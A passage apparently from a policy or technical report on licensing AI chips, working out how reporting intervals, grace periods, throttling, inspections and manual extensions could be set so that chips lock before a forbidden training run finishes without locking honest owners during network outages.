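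The rules also required the captain to report the vessel's position by other means every four hours if the transmitter failed. If the monitoring centre received nothing for 12 hours, it had to contact the captain or the owner. If this happened more than three times in a year, the authorities had to have the transmitter checked. Once a vessel with a failed transmitter returned to port, it could not leave until the transmitter worked, unless the centre gave it permission, for example to go for repairs.

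This response is more gradual than a single deadline. If a transmitter breaks at sea, the crew has to use a substitute, but the authority does not shut down the engine, and the restriction takes effect when it is safe. A chip authority could similarly accept reports by courier for a limited time, count repeated failures, and refuse a new long licence until the owner repaired the connection.

An authority monitoring AI chips would have less leverage than a fishing authority. A vessel has to come into port to refuel and sell its catch, and patrols can look for it at sea. A chip can stay in the same building for years, and its owner can send a finished model anywhere over a network. Location is also much better evidence of illegal fishing than of forbidden AI training. A vessel in closed waters is already under suspicion, but a chip in a permitted data centre could be doing permitted or forbidden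 work.

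## How could the reporting interval and the grace period be set together?

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much use each licence should allow. The authority could calculate two limits, one based on how much computing it wants to prevent and the other on the outages that honest owners have to survive. It could then check whether any combination of T and G satisfies both.

### Two limits

The upper limit is the time the owner's chips would need for the forbidden amount of computing at peak speed:

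W = forbidden operations / (number of chips × peak operations per chip per day)

An H100 can do about 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day at peak speed. If the owner has already partly trained a model in the open, only the remaining operations count.

The authority has to stop the violation before W has passed. If chips go silent right after a report, the lock has to come in time:

T + G ≤ W

If the chips keep reporting truthfully and the authority renews their licences automatically, it has to find the violation and act on it in time:

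T + D + time to respond ≤ W

The lower limit applies to the grace period, G, which has to outlast all but a stated share of outages. A one-day grace period would have outlasted eight of the ten cloud outages in the earlier table, and a three-day period would have outlasted nine. An authority that accepts false locks in one of ten such outages needs a grace period of a little over a day, and three days would leave some margin.

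The authority could also set the lower limit by cost. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their series on flexHEG, guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would usually count as a significant burden on AI developers, or 5% if regulations required it. Losing 1% of a year's running time means losing 88 hours. Even with no grace period, two 15-hour outages a year would stop an owner's chips for only 30 hours, so by this measure a training cluster could manage with a very short grace period. But the average doesn't show rare outages that last for weeks, and some services, such as a hospital's, can't stop for even an hour.

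If the shortest acceptable G is less than W, the authority can choose any T up to W − G. Otherwise no combination works, and the authority has to give up one of its conditions.

### Three cases

The forbidden amounts and minimum grace periods in this table are assumptions. All chips are H100s at peak speed, without spare licences.

| | Smuggled batch | Declared cluster, national rules | Declared cluster, treaty between rivals |
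|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Forbidden operations | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Time to reach them (W) | 117 days | 11.7 days | 28 hours |
| Shortest acceptable G | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Longest T that fits | 114 days | 8.7 days | none |

For the smuggled batch, the two limits are far apart. With monthly licences and a two-week grace period, the chips would lock after 44 days at the latest, having done at most 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a chip is useful for five years, the smuggler's customer gets about 2.4% of its working life, which may be too little to pay for.

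However, three such batches working on the same model could together pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to counter unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, W falls to 11.7 days, so weekly licences with three days' grace would fit within that limit but monthly ones would not.

The choice of design may matter more than the length of the licence. Smugglers have to switch chips off to move them, and a chip with the embedded design has no allowance when it restarts, so it would arrive locked. The smugglers could still send its licence requests through the company that bought it legally. The authority would then keep renewing the licence until a location check or an inspection revealed the theft, and shorter licences would help only after that point.

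Suppose that, under national rules, the authority needs two days to analyse a report from the cluster and three more to obtain and enforce an order to stop. With daily reports, it could take until day 6 to stop a violator that keeps reporting, which is well within the 11.7 days. With weekly reports, it would take until day 12, which is just too late, although a cluster that stopped reporting would lock on day 10 if it had three days' grace. The authority could therefore choose daily reports and a grace period of seven days. Chips that stopped reporting would lock on day 8, and honest owners would have more than twice the minimum grace period.

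These limits would soon need revising. If the chips were three times as fast, W would fall to 3.9 days. A three-day grace period would still fit, but only if the chips reported at least every 20 hours or so.

**The cluster under a treaty.** The treaty in this example forbids runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the cluster could complete in 28 hours. With hourly reports and a one-day grace period, the chips would lock three hours before such a run could finish, but two of the ten cloud outages lasted longer than a day. With a three-day grace period, the chips would lock almost two days after the run could have finished. The states might even want a two-week grace period, so that they could settle a dispute before anyone's chips stopped.

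The states could keep the grace period and instead limit how many chips may work together. With hourly reports, a three-day grace period would be safe for about 38,000 chips, and a two-week grace period for about 8,300.

The states could also give up the lock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a form of licensing that shows the other side what the chips are doing but gives it no veto. There would be no false locks, and G would no longer matter. However, the states would have to find a violation and respond within 28 hours, which seems unrealistic for governments that distrust each other. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, they would have 11.7 days.

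Even a suitable combination of T and G works only if the lock can withstand a state's attempts to break it. Scher and Thiergart think firmware licences are very unlikely to be secure against state actors, though they suggest that security cameras or other ways of detecting tampering could help.

### Why a shorter T is not the same as a shorter G

Shortening either T or G by a day makes the worst-case lock come a day sooner, but the two changes affect honest owners very differently. In every row of the next table, silent chips lock after four days. The last column applies the earlier false-lock formula to a three-and-a-half-day outage, for chips that renew when their licences run out.

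| Reporting interval T | Grace period G | First signal | Chips locked by the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 day | day 3 | 83% |
| 2 days | 2 days | day 2 | 75% |
| 1 day | 3 days | day 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 3 days and 23 hours | hour 1 | 0% |

The last row is better for both sides. The authority learns within an hour that a chip has stopped reporting, and no honest owner loses a chip. If the total time before a chip locks is fixed, it makes sense to have chips report as often as is practical and use the rest of that time as the grace period.

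Chen and colleagues divide the detection time similarly when detecting crashed computers. Their procedure calculates the heartbeat interval and the tolerance from limits on detection time and false alarms. In their example, the detector has to notice a crash within 30 seconds and may raise one false alarm a month on average, while the network loses 1% of messages. The procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a tolerance of 20.03 seconds, so the tolerance takes up two thirds of the 30 seconds. A false alarm then occurs only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

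That calculation assumes each message is lost independently. A network outage blocks every report until it ends, so reporting more often doesn't help a chip survive the outage. Frequent reports are useful because they leave more time for the grace period and give the authority an early signal.

Frequent reporting adds little burden while the network works, and it lets the authority compare sites when reports are missed. If twenty sites in a region stop reporting in the same hour, the cause is probably a cable or a cloud provider. If one site stops while its neighbours keep reporting, the authority can phone the owner. It could not make this comparison with monthly reports, because it would not expect to hear from most sites for weeks. A false alarm leads only to a phone call, whereas locking chips by mistake can stop a training run.

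Frequent contact is harder for isolated sites, where each report may need a courier, and for chips that burn a fuse for every licence. The authority could give the fuse-burning chips separate schedules for reporting and licence renewal. They could, for example, report every hour but renew once a fortnight, and the licence alone would then determine when they lock.

### Lessons from file servers

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a similar choice for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. The server gives each computer a lease, a promise that nobody will change the file for a set time without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until the lease expires. A short lease limits this delay, but computers have to renew it more often.

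If a computer reads files R times a second and each lease lasts t seconds, the renewal traffic, compared with checking before every read, is approximately

1 / (1 + R × t)

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on a workstation that was compiling software. At that rate, a 10-second lease cuts this traffic to about 10%, and a 30-second lease to about 4%. With 10-second leases, the server's total load was within 5% of what it would be with leases that never expired. Longer leases would have reduced the load only slightly more and made everyone wait longer for a silent computer.

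A fleet of 100,000 chips with one licence each needs 28 renewals a second if licences last an hour, and 1.2 if they last a day. Moving from hourly to daily licences therefore saves the authority about 27 renewals a second and delays the worst-case lock by 23 hours, while moving from daily to monthly saves only about one more and delays the lock by another 29 days. An authority that renews licences online has little reason to choose monthly ones.

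If renewals are expensive, the best interval is longer, but not in proportion. Suppose each round of renewals costs c, and every extra day of T causes harm worth v per day. The daily cost is then

c / T + v × T

This is lowest when T equals the square root of c / v. If a courier costs 100 times as much as an online renewal, the best interval is ten times as long.

Gray and Cheriton also describe a way to renew many leases at once. For system files that almost never change, the server regularly broadcasts one extension to all computers. To change a file, it leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. An authority could publish one signed list of chips that may keep running, and leave out those it wants to stop. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, simulated grouped leases on a record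 of web traffic and found that they reduced the messages at servers by 40%.

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports that renewals made up 93% of all requests in one installation of Chubby, a Google service that coordinates programs in data centres. Google had designed intermediate servers that could each renew for 10,000 or more programs with a single request. But each program would then depend on two machines, so Burrows expected interruptions to become at least twice as frequent. A licence server for a whole chip site would have the same drawback.

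The comparison with file servers is limited because Gray and Cheriton assume that clocks work properly and that nobody cheats. If a computer's clock runs slow, it may keep using a lease that the server considers expired, and a chip's owner has a motive to cause this fault. A server recovering from a crash has to honour the leases it granted earlier. Likewise, an authority that lost its records would have to assume that every chip held a full licence.

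### Cutting the links before the lock

Chubby also has a grace period, but it restricts what programs can do during it. A lease lasts 12 seconds by default. If a program can't renew it, Chubby holds back the program's requests for up to 45 seconds and warns the program so that it can pause. If contact returns in time, the program continues without a restart. Replacing a failed main server usually took a few seconds and occasionally 30, so the grace period was long enough for the failures Google expected.

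A chip that misses a report could first lose some of its abilities, as in flexHEG's fallback mode, and lock only later. O'Gara and colleagues mention throttling a single capability. The most useful one to throttle may be the connection between chips, because large training runs depend on it.

Suppose the treaty cluster reports every hour. If the chips miss a report, they cut their fast connections to everything outside their own group of 128, and two weeks later they lock. At peak speed, the whole cluster could do 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the first hour. A single group could then add about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> before the lock. The total is about 5% of the forbidden amount, so the two-week grace period would be short enough after all.

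Throttling would not affect work that fits into one group, such as most chatbots, small scientific jobs and the training of small models. It would interrupt large training runs, and climate models or other simulations that run on thousands of chips. If groups were much smaller than 128 chips, throttling could affect chatbots too, because large models run on several chips at once.

For an honest company that mainly trains large models, throttling is therefore almost as disruptive as a lock. In the earlier example with two outages, the company would lose 28 of the 30 hours a year, since only the first hour of each outage is spared. But the chips would stay on and keep their allowance, so training could resume once the connection returned.

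A violator could use training methods that need little communication between groups. Together, the groups could still do 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in two weeks, twelve times the forbidden amount. Petrie and Aarne suggest a different obstacle, delaying unexplained data from outside a cluster. They think a delay of even a few seconds might be enough to slow attempts to combine separate workloads, and chatbot users could probably tolerate that.

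The hardware is not ready either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already count the data that passes through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and a licence could set a maximum. However, the chip would need extra logic to enforce that maximum. The limit would also have to cover PCIe, the connection to the rest of the server, because training data can travel that way too.

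Another way to spare ordinary work is to require licences only for very large training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this as one option, but the chips would have to recognise large runs reliably.

### Grace periods that shrink

The authority could also give large clusters less grace than small ones. For a forbidden amount of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, daily reports and a maximum of two weeks, the longest safe grace periods would be:

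| H100s in the cluster | Longest safe G |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 10.7 days |
| 50,000 | 1.3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 hours |

Setting a different term for each computer has a precedent in Gray and Cheriton's server. Large owners can also afford several independent connections. If each of two lines is down 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

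However, the clusters with the shortest grace periods are the ones that lose most from a false lock, and a second line doesn't help if the authority's own servers fail. Owners would also have a reason to split a cluster among several companies on paper, or to cut contact and then cable several small clusters together. The authority would have to count such chips together, as with the limit on offline chip-hours.

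The grace period could also shrink each time it is used. Suppose an owner gets 14 days for the first silence in a year, 7 for the second, 3.5 for the third and so on. The total for the year would stay below 28 days, however often the connection failed. With a fixed grace period of 14 days, twelve silences could add up to 168 days.

However, this rule punishes owners with poor networks. Sudan's exam shutdowns, at about three hours a day, would reduce the grace period to less than three hours within a week. The authority could deduct the hours an owner uses instead of halving the period each time. Even then, a hostile government or an attacker could use up an honest owner's grace by repeatedly cutting the connection. The chip would also need a lasting record of earlier silences, or the authority would have to adjust the grace in each new licence.

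### Sending an inspector

If an inspector can reach a silent site quickly, the authority can allow a longer grace period. The visit has to satisfy the same kind of limit:

T + travel time + time to respond ≤ W

In the treaty case, with hourly reports and a one-day journey, an inspector would reach the site after 25 hours, three hours before the cluster could finish the forbidden run. With daily reports, the inspector would arrive after 48 hours, 20 hours after the run could have finished.

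The inspectors would need to read the meters and logs on site, or confirm that the chips are off or disconnected from each other.

A large outage could also stop many sites from reporting at once. If it affected 20 sites and the authority had five teams that each visited one site a day, the last visits would be on the fourth day. That would be soon enough under the national rules but not under the treaty. A violator could wait for a real outage and hope to be visited last, so the teams should start with the sites with the smallest W.

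Under a treaty, the host state could also delay the inspectors' entry. The other states could treat this as a violation, but they couldn't shorten the grace period of a disconnected chip. A safer rule would give chips a short grace period by default and let the inspectors extend it once they had checked the site.

### Extending a licence by hand

The authority's staff could also extend licences without a visit, using the short emergency licences described earlier. This would let the authority set a short grace period and still help owners in unusually long outages. To get an extension, a violator would have to lie to a person instead of staying silent, and the lie would leave evidence of intent.

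The authority has to include the maximum number of extensions in its calculation. If it allows m extensions of E days each:

T + G + m × E ≤ W

Under the national rules, with daily reports, a three-day grace period and three-day extensions, two extensions would fit within the limit of 11.7 days, and the chips would lock on day 10. A third would delay the lock to day 13. In the treaty case, not even one extension would fit.

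Staff may start to approve requests routinely, especially if refusing could stop an important customer's work and approving seems harmless. They should therefore check the claim against evidence the owner doesn't control, such as reports from neighbouring sites or network monitoring. This works well for a regional outage but not for a cable fault at a single site, which looks the same from outside whether it is accidental or deliberate.

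Extensions also require someone to be available to sign them. If G is four hours, the authority needs staff at night and on holidays, and if a treaty requires several states to sign each extension, each state would need such staff. If the authority's own systems have failed, its staff may be unable to sign anything, so manual extensions can't replace a grace period long enough to cover such failures.
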